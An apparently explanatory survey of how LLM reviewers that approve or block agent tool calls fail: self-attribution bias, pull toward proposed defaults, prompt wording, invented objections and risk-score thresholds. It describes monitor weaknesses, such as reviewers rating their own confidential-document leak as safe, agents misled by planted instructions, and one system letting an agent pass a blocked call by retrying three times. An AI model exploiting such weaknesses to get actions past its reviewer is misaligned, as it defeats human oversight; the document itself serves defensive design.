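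The largest shifts occurred in the email simulation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

### Implied and stated authorship

Telling a model who wrote an action had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues took a baseline prompt that did not mention authorship and added a statement that either the model itself or another model had written the patch. A model's average ratings under the three prompts typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The statements appeared only in new conversations, so the test doesn't show whether they would help when a model is reviewing its own earlier message.

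The effect was strongest when the model had written the action itself. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as the reviewer's earlier message, the ratings often barely changed. Shared blind spots can't explain the effect, because a model that misses the same flaw when writing and reviewing code should also miss it in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own output, but have not identified how.

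Ratings of the 200 computer-use situations were an exception, shifting noticeably even though the tested models had not produced the actions. Results for essays the models had not written are harder to interpret. The paper's text says models more often favoured essays presented as their own, but one of its tables, read according to its caption, shows seven of ten models becoming more critical on average.

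*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found a large effect when it tested 14 models without reasoning on errors that the researchers had inserted. It attributed the same errors either to the user or to the model. The models corrected the user's errors but missed identical ones attributed to themselves, a "blind spot" that the paper puts at 64.5%. For errors that models made naturally, the method gives only a lower bound, showing that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise concludes that whether a model flags errors in a text depends mainly on the role attached to the text, such as user or assistant.

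These studies differ on how much it matters that the model wrote the text, but they all support copying the action into a new conversation and presenting it in a user's message. Whether to use a different model as well is a separate decision. In the bug-fix test, models that rated their own patches in a new conversation achieved an AUROC of 0.99, so changing the conversation was enough.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce bias in a model's verdicts. In Huang's experiments, reasoning reduced the largest biases toward an answer word or position. Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget and found no consistent reduction in self-attribution bias, though longer reasoning weakened it in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning makes the task less like judging something the model has just written.

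### Why fixed test sets miss the effect

Developers usually test a check on a stored set of labelled actions because collecting and labelling new ones takes work. Testing this way can completely hide self-attribution bias.

Suppose a developer plans to have an agent judge its own commands through follow-up questions. To test this, the developer takes commands that an older model wrote, inserts each one as the agent's earlier message, and asks for a risk rating. Since the agent did not write these commands, the bias is likely to be small, and the ratings separate safe commands from dangerous ones well. After deployment, the agent judges commands it has just written and rates the dangerous ones as less risky. The threshold that worked on the test commands now lets more dangerous commands through.

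Khullar and colleagues observed this pattern on the bug fixes. In the two self-attributed arrangements, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89 when models judged their own patches, and 0.99 in both when the patches came from a different model. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about which model produced which figure. One caption indicates that GPT-5 rated its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other. If so, the reviewer changed as well as the authorship. Tests of many pairs of models support the general claim better, since the shifts were concentrated in cases where the same model wrote and rated the patch.

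A realistic test therefore needs new actions from the agent that the check will review. The developer can ask for a verdict on each action in the conversation that produced it, then ask again in a new conversation. The difference between the two verdicts measures the bias. The developer would have to generate new actions whenever the agent model changes.

Khullar and colleagues obtained harmful actions by planting instructions in the code and discarding the cases in which the model ignored them. It is difficult to collect enough cases this way from an agent that resists most such instructions, and the few that remain might be unusually deceptive. The study also used short, simple tasks, so it does not show what happens to the bias in a session with hundreds of tool calls.

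A flip pair cannot replace this comparison, because a model can favour its own commands under both wordings and still have a yes-lean of zero.

### The proposed call as a default

Even when the question is moved to a new conversation, the reviewer can still see that an agent proposed the action. The reviewer might treat the proposal as a default, meaning an option that takes effect unless someone overrides it.

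The software, by contrast, often blocks calls by default. In ShadowMem, a check described in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a tool call runs only if a model acting as judge approves it. Otherwise, the software blocks the call and reports the reason to a person. But the judge is still shown only one complete plan, and can approve it without considering an alternative.

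People often keep a default even when changing it is easy. Early results for language models were mixed. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated a classic experiment in which respondents divide a budget between highways and car safety, varying which division was described as the current one. All the simulated respondents favoured whichever division was described as current, though GPT-4o did so less than the others. But Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that a later comparison of 20 models found that they preferred change on average.

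#### Accepting a default in a game

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used a game structured like an approval check. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. In half the rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did.

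However, accepting the default was a good strategy, because the default was always the basket containing the most prizes. The models that always took it earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for the people in the study, 150 for random play and about 184 for the best possible play. Accepting every offer was therefore sensible, and approving nearly every routine tool call may be sensible for a reviewer too. It is more worrying that most models also accepted the default readily in rounds where it was not the best basket. These models all date from early 2025 or before.

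#### Preselected products

Newer models also keep defaults. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents bought groceries through a web browser, choosing between two products in each of six categories. When one product in each pair was preselected, agents bought it about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. Without a preselection, they bought the product designated as the target 50% of the time, because the researchers varied which product that was.

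Reasoning helped some models much more than others. It lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate from 84% to 48%, which is close to chance. But when the shop instead marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose that product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with reasoning.

Both products in each category were acceptable, so keeping the preselected one did no harm. The results show what models do when they have little reason to prefer either option, which is closest to a borderline approval. In an approval check, an agent's claim that a command is standard practice may act like the satisfaction label, and a reviewer that reasons at length has more opportunity to be persuaded by it. Codex's reviewer receives such remarks and Claude Code's does not, but neither company has published results testing this difference.

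#### How the wording changes the pull

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) measured the effect of a default under four wordings. Seven models played two economic games, with reasoning turned off where possible. Players decided how much to take from a shared resource in one game and how much to contribute to a common fund in the other. Each answer was a number from 0 to 30. The prompt stated a pre-filled answer, followed by a sentence about it.

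The researchers read the probability of each number directly from the model and calculated

net pull = P(value when pre-filled) − P(same value with no default)

| Sentence after the pre-filled value | Net pull, resource game | Net pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value has been pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
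| The value is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

A net pull of 0.53 means that pre-filling a number made the model 53 percentage points more likely to choose it. The sentence that gave the model the most freedom had the smallest effect in both games. When the pre-filled amount was 26, which no sensible strategy would lead to, one model (Qwen3.5-9B) chose it 27% of the time with the first sentence, 90% with the second and never with the third.

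These figures probably overstate the pull a default would have in an approval check. The pull was weaker when the models had three options instead of 31, and a yes-or-no check has only two. The prompt also introduced the default with the words "Your extraction this round", followed by the number, so some of the pull could come from the models treating the number as their own decision rather than from respect for a default. Still, "The agent will run this command unless you object" and "The agent has suggested this command; decide whether to run it" might produce different verdicts, and a developer who tests only one of them won't know what verdicts the other produces.

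#### Information or inertia

A model might follow a default because it takes it as a recommendation, or because it tends to leave things as they are. Jhang tried to separate these explanations with 32 everyday decisions between two options. The models estimated the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. In some versions, Jhang labelled an option as the current state of affairs or as a pre-filled choice, and told the models that the label was random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option.

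The random labels had no confirmed effect in any of the tests, which covered models including GPT-6.1 sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the advice had a large effect. This contrast suggests that models follow defaults largely because defaults usually carry information. Jhang cautions that failing to confirm an effect does not prove it absent. The models were also estimating probabilities rather than making decisions.

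A proposed tool call carries information in the same way, since a capable agent chose it for a reason. But the agent proposed every action the reviewer sees, including the harmful ones, so the fact that an action was proposed cannot help the reviewer tell harmful actions from harmless ones. It can only make the reviewer more willing to approve actions in general, which moves the criterion. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, a reviewer who gives weight to the proposal also gives weight to the attacker's choice.

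### Who has to prove the case

When a reviewer cannot tell whether an action is acceptable, the wording of the instruction can determine whether the action runs. The action runs under "Reject the action only if it violates the user's intent", because the burden of proof is on rejection, but not under "Approve the action only if the user has authorised it", which places that burden on approval.

If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", deleting the branches on the shared server does not plainly violate the request, so a reviewer following the first instruction would probably allow it. But the user has not plainly authorised the deletion either, so a reviewer following the second would block it. If the user had written "delete the old branches on the server", a reviewer following either instruction would allow the command.

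In an invented example, a reviewer finds 40 of 1,000 actions unclear, and eight of those 40 are harmful. If it is told to approve unclear actions and always does so, all 40 run, which adds eight false approvals. If it is told to block them and always does so, none run, which adds 32 false blocks. Neither instruction helps the reviewer identify the eight harmful actions. The better instruction depends on how much harm a false approval does compared with a false block.

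No published test appears to compare the two instructions on the same tool calls. The two stages of Claude Code's classifier differ in both their instructions and how much they reason, so the published figures can't show how much the instruction matters.

The surrounding software also sets a burden of proof, which may differ from the one in the prompt. ShadowMem's software requires an approval before anything runs. The software in *The Verifier Tax* accepted the agent's latest proposal after three rejections in a turn, so an agent could get a call through without approval if it kept trying. A developer who writes a strict prompt should also check what the software does after a timeout, an unreadable answer or repeated refusals.

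Even a plainly worded question may lead a reviewer to answer "yes" only when there is a good reason to. If an action is unclear, the reviewer would then answer "no" to "Should it run?" because nothing clearly permits the action, and "no" to "Should it be blocked?" because nothing clearly prohibits it. Its yes-lean would be negative even if it had no preference for the word "no". This could explain some of the lean toward "no" on moral questions, though nobody seems to have tested it.

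A developer can test this by stating the burden of proof in both questions. If the instruction is to approve only authorised actions, the reviewer should answer "no" to "Should it run?" and "yes" to "Should it be blocked?" when an action is unclear, which gives a yes-lean of zero. If a negative lean disappears under this instruction, the missing rule caused it, and changing the answer words would not have been the right fix.

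The question can also hint at the expected answer. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to rent or buy a home. Compared with a neutral question, a statement ending in "right?" changed agreement by between +32 and −32 percentage points. Older models tended to agree more when the question was worded this way, and newer ones less. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 to −32 points over successive generations.

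Adding "maybe?" instead raised agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh points out that "maybe" also weakens the claim, so a model may reasonably accept it more often. A developer could easily misjudge how such wording will shift a model's answers, since ending a check with "This command is safe, right?" might make an old reviewer model more lenient and its replacement stricter.

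### An experiment on tool calls

There appears to be no published experiment that isolates the effect of presenting a tool call as the default. The experiments on defaults did not use tool calls, and the experiments on tool calls did not vary the default. A developer could settle the matter for a particular reviewer by presenting each call in five ways:

1. "The agent proposes this command. Should we approve it?"
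2. "The agent proposes this command. Should we block it?"
3. "The agent proposes this command. Run or do not run?"
4. A menu of several actions, which marks one of them as the agent's proposal.
5. The same menu without the mark.

For the branch deletion, the menu could offer deleting the branches on the server, deleting only the user's local branches, listing the branches and asking the user, or doing nothing. The order should vary, since an option's position can affect the answer.

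Comparing the marked menu with the unmarked one isolates the effect of the default. If a menu were compared with "Run or do not run?" instead, any difference in the reviewer's decisions might come from the new alternatives the menu adds.

Each command should appear with two user requests, one that authorises it and one that doesn't, so that the correct verdict depends on the request. When the check is a menu, selecting the command counts as running it.

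The table gives invented false-approval rates for three reviewers.

| Reviewer | "Approve?" | "Block?" | "Run or do not run?" | Menu, proposal marked | Menu, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally lenient | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Pulled toward "yes" | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Favours the proposal | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% |

Without the two menus, the first and third reviewers would look identical. Real results would be less clear-cut, because even a reviewer that ignored the mark would probably sometimes choose one of the menu's alternatives over the command.

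If removing the mark from the agent's proposed action reduces false approvals and leaves false blocks unchanged, the reviewer is better at telling actions that should be approved from those that should be blocked, and the developer has a good reason to remove it. If false blocks rise as false approvals fall, the reviewer may only have become stricter, and an "approve only if" instruction might achieve the same thing without a menu.

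A sixth version would use Jhang's method and mark one option at random, telling the reviewer that the mark is random. If the reviewer favours the agent's proposal but ignores a random mark, it is treating the proposal as evidence. If it favours both, it tends to follow whatever the prompt singles out.

All versions should run in new conversations, with the command in a user's message, so that self-attribution does not interfere. The developer can then repeat the first three as follow-up questions in the agent's own conversation to see how much approval rises. Every action appears in every version, so McNemar's test applies to each comparison. If the mark changes the verdict on 10% of actions, and three quarters of those changes are in the same direction, the test needs about 290 actions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

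## Open critique instead of a verdict

Most of the checks described so far make the reviewer choose from listed answers, such as "yes" and "no". A developer can instead ask for an open critique, in which the reviewer writes about the proposed action in its own words. The software still has to allow or block the action, so a further step must turn the critique into a decision.

In a critique-first check, the reviewer writes its critique and then gives a verdict in the same reply. This needs only one model call, but the reviewer must end with one of the options listed in the prompt, so a bias toward one word or position could still affect the verdict. In a transcribed check, the reviewer writes only the critique, and a second model, the reader, reports which decision the critique supports. This removes the options from the reviewer's prompt but requires a second call.

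### Huang's free-text experiment

Huang tried transcription on the moral dilemmas he had used for his yes-or-no prompts. He gave a model each dilemma with its two courses of action, and the model wrote what it would do. Models from two families then labelled the reply as choosing one course, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. They were to report the stated decision without judging the dilemma themselves.

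The models rarely avoided choosing. Both readers found that the model had committed to a course in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, which came from 21 of the 23 configurations. They gave the same label to 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course at all. Reversing the order of the readers' own options changed no committed label in 2,257 comparisons.

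Huang also labelled 120 difficult replies without seeing the readers' labels. When he and a reader both found a commitment, they disagreed about its direction only once. He agreed with the readers less often about whether a reply contained a commitment, 88% of the time with one and 78% with the other.

The free-text decisions correlated with the stances Huang had calculated from ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas, so a model tended to support the same courses of action in both formats. But a correlation isn't affected by a uniform shift, so it could stay the same even if writing freely made a model slightly more willing to act in every dilemma.

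An open critique lists no answer options, so the reviewer can't favour a particular answer word, letter or option order. But it can still favour the action itself, perhaps because it sets a low bar for safety or wrote the command. If its critique reflects that bias, a reader who reports the critique's decision accurately will still report a bad decision.

The high commitment rate may also depend on Huang's prompt, which asked for a decision. If asked only "What could go wrong with this command?", a reviewer might list risks without saying whether to run it. "Should it run? Answer in your own words" still invites a reply that begins with "yes". "What should happen to this command, and why?" would be closer to Huang's method.

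### Instructions for the reader

The reader labeling an open critique needs rules for replies that discuss several possibilities. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which measures how often models give in to pressure from users, has its labelers record the final commitment of the whole reply. Mentioning an option doesn't count as choosing it, and hedging doesn't cancel a choice. Replies that support incompatible answers get a separate label from replies that commit to nothing.

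*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the reader not to solve the question again and to treat the reply as data, not instructions. An approval check needs the second rule because a critique may quote a malicious instruction from the command it discusses.

The reader also needs a rule for conditional approval, such as "Run it once there is a backup." If there is no backup, the software should block the command and tell the agent what is missing. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a tool call, block it or, in cases like this, return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the software blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the feedback.

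### Does a critique improve the verdict?

The closest evidence on tool calls comes from checks that reason only about actions an earlier stage has flagged. This reasoning can clear a flagged action but can't catch one the earlier stage missed. In Anthropic's two-stage check, the reasoning stage nearly eliminated false blocks but let more overeager actions through.

The check in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reduced safety much less. Its reasoning stage released only one of 238 flagged malicious calls, while the share of benign calls flagged fell by 8.4 percentage points. The gain was modest, since about a third of benign tasks still had a flag. The reasoning stage had no access to tool outputs, so it could not verify where a call's arguments came from, and it tended to keep flags in uncertain cases.

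Neither result isolates the effect of writing a critique, and in Anthropic's check the instructions change along with the reasoning. No published study appears to compare a bare verdict with one that follows a written critique, using the same tool calls and otherwise identical instructions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, ran a more controlled comparison using answers to medical and scientific questions. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether each answer met a stated criterion, giving a verdict alone, a critique followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by a critique. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models.

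Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Writing the critique first caught more unmet criteria but also rejected more criteria that the answer met. In an approval check, this would mean fewer false approvals and more false blocks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. A stronger reviewer might not have this problem.

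A developer might also want the critique to cover a checklist of items such as permission, reversibility and backups. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all the criteria in one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller model more likely to say that criteria were met, which could cause an approval check to miss a problem. A separate call for each item would avoid this but cost more.

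Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found no benefit from reasoning in content moderation. He trained the same small Llama model to label harmful text, either with or without writing its reasoning first. He measured F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. However, reasoning may help more in an approval check, where the model may have to work out what a command does. Na also suggests that current moderation tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

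In *RTLC* (2026), critique improved on a simple vote. A model produced several candidate verdicts on the same item, then compared their strengths and weaknesses before giving a final answer. The final answer differed from the majority vote on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. If it had a 50% chance of being right on each of those items, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. An approval check using this method would need several model calls for each action.

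### When the reasons follow the conclusion

A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change the verdict and might merely defend it. If the model reasons before its visible reply, it may have considered the explanation before reaching the verdict, so their order in the reply matters less.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in seven of eight settings, critiques supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This could be because the model wrote the critique to fit the verdict. A developer shouldn't treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the verdict is right.

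Putting the critique first doesn't guarantee that it shapes the decision. When Na had a trained model rewrite its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. The model's internal state also pointed to the verdict early in the reasoning. Na cites Turpin et al. (2023) and Lanham et al. (2023) as earlier evidence that models often write reasons to justify an answer they have already reached.

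*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that drew opposite conclusions from the same fact when checking whether a research answer had correctly identified five museum objects. The judge noted that an erhu, a Chinese fiddle, belongs to the huqin family, and accepted the answer. Given a false hint that the answer was wrong, it noted the same relationship but called the identification incorrect. It was more confident in this wrong verdict (0.92) than in its original one (0.82).

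Hints that asserted a belief influenced the judge about two to three times as much as hints that only told it to check something. An approval prompt should therefore include an instruction to check, for example, whether a backup exists, without suggesting that the command is probably unsafe.

### Invented objections

A reviewer asked to find faults may report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of over 700 short programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". Another asked for the verdict, followed by an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was "no". The table shows the results for HumanEval, one of the three sets of programs.

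| Model | Verdict only: faulty accepted | Verdict only: correct rejected | With explanation and fix: faulty accepted | With explanation and fix: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |

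With the longer prompt, all five models accepted fewer faulty programs and rejected more correct ones. Most became stricter without becoming much better at telling the two apart. Gemini's sensitivity (*d′*) stayed at about 2.0, Mistral's fell from 1.9 to 1.7, and Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5. Claude's rose from 2.6 to 2.9, but this depends on a handful of accepted faulty programs. GPT-4o's can't be calculated for the longer prompt because it accepted no faulty programs.

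The verdict came first in both prompts, so writing the explanation could not have led the models to reject correct programs. The request for an explanation and a fix must have influenced the verdict, perhaps by suggesting that there was something to fix. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about critique-first checks, but Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which analysing code step by step before the verdict outperformed a simple prompt.

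Jin and Chen also classified the reasons given for 4,190 wrong rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would show the program failing. Another 14.1% added a requirement that was not in the task, and 13.2% were claims of an error at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Complaints about style or speed were rare.

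Reviewers invent objections to tool calls too. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had a reviewer comment on an agent's calls before execution, so that the agent could revise them. The first version of the reviewer often objected that a valid call was incomplete because it had no results, even though the call had not yet run. Unnecessary rounds of review occurred in 23% of cases. Adding an instruction that a tool call by itself is a complete response reduced this to 8%.

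Ta and colleagues say that their best reviewer corrected 36.8% of wrong calls and spoiled 11.7% of right ones, and describe this as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about three to one. But right calls are usually much more common than wrong ones. If *e* is the share of calls the agent gets wrong, review improves the total only when

0.368*e* > 0.117(1 − *e*)

which requires *e* to be above 24%. An agent that made fewer mistakes would do better without the reviewer.

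But these rates don't fit the paper's accuracy figures. Without review, the agent was right on 90.9% of tasks that needed a tool. The two rates imply that review would lower this to about 84%, but Ta and colleagues report a rise to 91.8%. They probably calculated the rates over different cases, so the accuracy figures are safer evidence. On longer customer-service tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All the gain came from telecom tasks, while results for airlines and shops fell slightly.

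*StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to check tool calls. In about a quarter of the model's false alarms, the context contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely. The model could give too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious message and too little to what the agent had permission to do.

Critics can also find too little fault. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics in every pairing of models endorsed wrong proposals more often than they invented objections to correct ones. On visual puzzles, at least 89% of the judge's wrong acceptances came from adopting the proposer's rule and rerunning its worked examples without testing the rule on the new case. A reviewer of tool calls could make a similar mistake by checking only the files the agent chose to list.

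A completed correction can also make the next review more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) compared a history containing an earlier review and repair with unrelated text of the same length. The history reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, but did not detectably improve the models' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. The added leniency was beneficial in that test, but in an approval check it could help a dangerous command pass on the second attempt.

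### One command, four replies

Suppose a user asks an agent to "free up space in the database", and the agent proposes `DROP TABLE orders_2023;`, which would permanently delete a table of old orders. No other table depends on it, but it has no backup, so the check should block the command for now. The four replies below are invented.

| Reviewer's reply | Reader's label | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
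| "Yes." | None needed | The software deletes the table |
| "This deletes the 2023 orders, and I can see no backup. Don't run it until there is one." | Block | The agent makes a backup and proposes the command again |
| "The tables are linked, so this will also delete current orders. Don't run it." | Block | The agent shows that the tables are not linked and proposes the command again |
| "This can't be undone. There may be a backup, and the user may not mind losing the data." | No commitment | The software asks a person |

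The critique that names the missing backup gives the agent something useful to do. The false objection also blocks the command, but for the wrong reason. If the agent disproves it and the reviewer then approves the command, the user still loses the orders. If a backup had existed, the same objection would have wrongly blocked the command.

The reader should label both critiques "block", even if the claim about linked tables seems doubtful. It receives only the critique, so it has less information than the reviewer and should not overrule the reviewer. The software can test the claim by looking for links in the database. For code, Jin and Chen propose a similar safeguard that tests both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version before accepting an objection. After the agent responds, the next review should start in a new conversation and consider the whole command again, not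 just whether the agent answered the last objection.

The last reply mentions a real risk but gives no recommendation. Huang recommends escalating such replies instead of forcing them into a decision. They made up 1% to 2% of his sample. If tool calls produced them at the same rate, a person would get 10 to 20 questions for every 1,000 reviewed actions. A person who sees only the command may approve it without much thought, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. The software should therefore show the critique and ask the question the reviewer left open, here whether a backup exists.

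## Risk scores and where to set the threshold

A critique can explain a danger, but a person or program still has to read it and decide whether to block the action. With a risk score, the reviewer rates how dangerous the proposed action is, and the software blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, and so explicitly sets how readily actions are approved.

An early version of the Codex reviewer worked this way. In *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a change to the product's source code, the software approved an action automatically only if its risk score was below 80, and refused it if the reviewer timed out or gave a malformed answer. OpenAI could have made this check stricter by replacing 80 with 60, whereas making a yes-or-no check stricter requires a developer to reword the prompt and test the new wording.

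### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action costs *p* × *L* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*L* + *c*)

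Two of the earlier examples were deleting a branch on a shared server and deleting a database table with no backup. A colleague may have a copy of the branch, but the table would be gone for good. The harm values below are invented and are measured relative to the harm of one false block.

| | Deleting the branch | Deleting the table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a harmful deletion runs (*L*) | 20 | 500 |
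| Cost of a false block (*c*) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold, *c*/(*L* + *c*) | 1/21 = 4.8% | 1/501 = 0.2% |
| Expected cost of allowing when *p* is 1% | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Expected cost of blocking when *p* is 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a 1% chance of harm, the check should allow the branch deletion and block the table deletion.

The rule also gives the ratio that any threshold *t* implies, *L*/*c* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. A reviewer that approves whenever an action is more likely harmless than harmful has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if losing the table is no worse than a needless retry. A threshold of 80% would make sense only if a false block were four times as bad as the harm. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended that, so the 80 in the early Codex reviewer was probably not a probability.

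The threshold can matter as much as the quality of the reviewer. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, the criterion that minimises the expected cost is

criterion = (1/*d′*) × ln[*Lh* / (*c*(1 − *h*))]

where *c* is again the cost of a false block. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful and the reviewer has a *d′* of 2.88, the estimate for the first stage of Anthropic's classifier. When *L* is 20, the best criterion is −0.31, and the check blocks 4% of harmless actions and misses 13% of harmful ones. When *L* is 500, the best criterion is 0.81, and the same reviewer blocks 26% of harmless actions and misses 1.2% of harmful ones. Using either setting for the other kind of action would roughly triple the expected cost.

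The derivation assumes that a correct block causes no loss. If the block leaves a task unfinished, such as paying an invoice, the developer should subtract the resulting loss from *L*.

It also leaves out the option of asking a person. Suppose asking adds a loss of 0.2 and the person always decides correctly. For the branch deletion, asking then has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 1% and 80%. But if the person catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and never refuses a harmless one, asking is never the best choice. The software should then allow the command when *p* is below 4.8% and block it when *p* is higher.

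### Turning a rating into a probability

The rule needs a probability, so the developer has to use labelled cases to measure how often actions with each rating turn out to be harmful. A rating of 3 out of 10 does not mean a 30% chance of harm. Reading ratings that way would put even a rating of 1 above both thresholds.

In this invented example, a reviewer rates 500 harmless and 500 harmful actions from 0 to 10.

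| Rating | Harmless cases | Harmful cases | Share harmful in the test | Probability of harm in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 400 | 10 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 3–5 | 75 | 40 | 35% | 1.1% |
| 6–8 | 20 | 150 | 88% | 13% |
| 9–10 | 5 | 300 | 98% | 55% |

Half the test cases are harmful, but the last column assumes that only 2% of actions are harmful in ordinary use. For a rating of 3 to 5, the calculation is

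0.02 × (40/500) / [0.02 × (40/500) + 0.98 × (75/500)] = 1.1%

The check should therefore block branch deletions rated 6 or higher and table deletions rated 3 or higher. Thresholds based on the shares from the test set would block far too many actions, including every table deletion.

A score can rank actions almost perfectly and still give useless decisions at the wrong threshold. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. One probe for a Qwen model ranked the test cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but at its inherited threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.50, the same as guessing. Resetting only the threshold, using 24 labelled examples, raised this to 0.97. A Gemma probe went from 0.50 to 1.00 and a Mistral probe from 0.52 to 0.92. These were internal signals rather than stated ratings,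 but a stated rating can have the same fault.

*NEXUS* (2026) calibrated a risk score for the plans of tool-using agents. A small statistical model computes the score from nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities on labelled cases, reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5.

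Changing the system's two thresholds from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.70 did not change its F1 score, possibly because other parts of the system do most of the detection. The test set also had only about 64 plans, all synthetic.

A calibration that works for one kind of task may not work for another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human scores. A simple linear correction worked well for retail conversations, but the paper recommends setting corrections separately for each subject and measure. The safety measures diverged most from human judgment, so approval checks may be among the harder cases to calibrate.

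*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead sets the threshold by error rate. Its judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a limit, and the researchers use human-labelled cases to find a limit that keeps the error rate among those verdicts under a chosen cap. Otherwise, the judge searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person.

An approval check would need a cap on false approvals rather than on all errors, because a reviewer that approves everything makes few errors when harmful actions are rare. The cap is guaranteed to hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can violate that condition by writing commands unlike any of them.

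### Ways of getting the score

#### A stated number

The simplest way to get a risk score is to ask the model for a number. This works even with models that give developers only text output. However, a model often uses only a few different numbers, which limits how finely the threshold can be set.

#### The probability of the answer word

A developer who can see the model's probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as the score. This score varies smoothly, but it includes any lean toward "yes". Suppose a reviewer gives "yes" a probability of 97% when asked "Should it run?" about the branch deletion, and 8% when asked "Should it be blocked?" Read as probabilities of harm, these answers give 3% and 8%. The threshold of 4.8% lies between them, so the deletion runs under the first wording and is blocked under the second. When the threshold is this low, even a small yes-lean, here 0.05, can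 change the decision.

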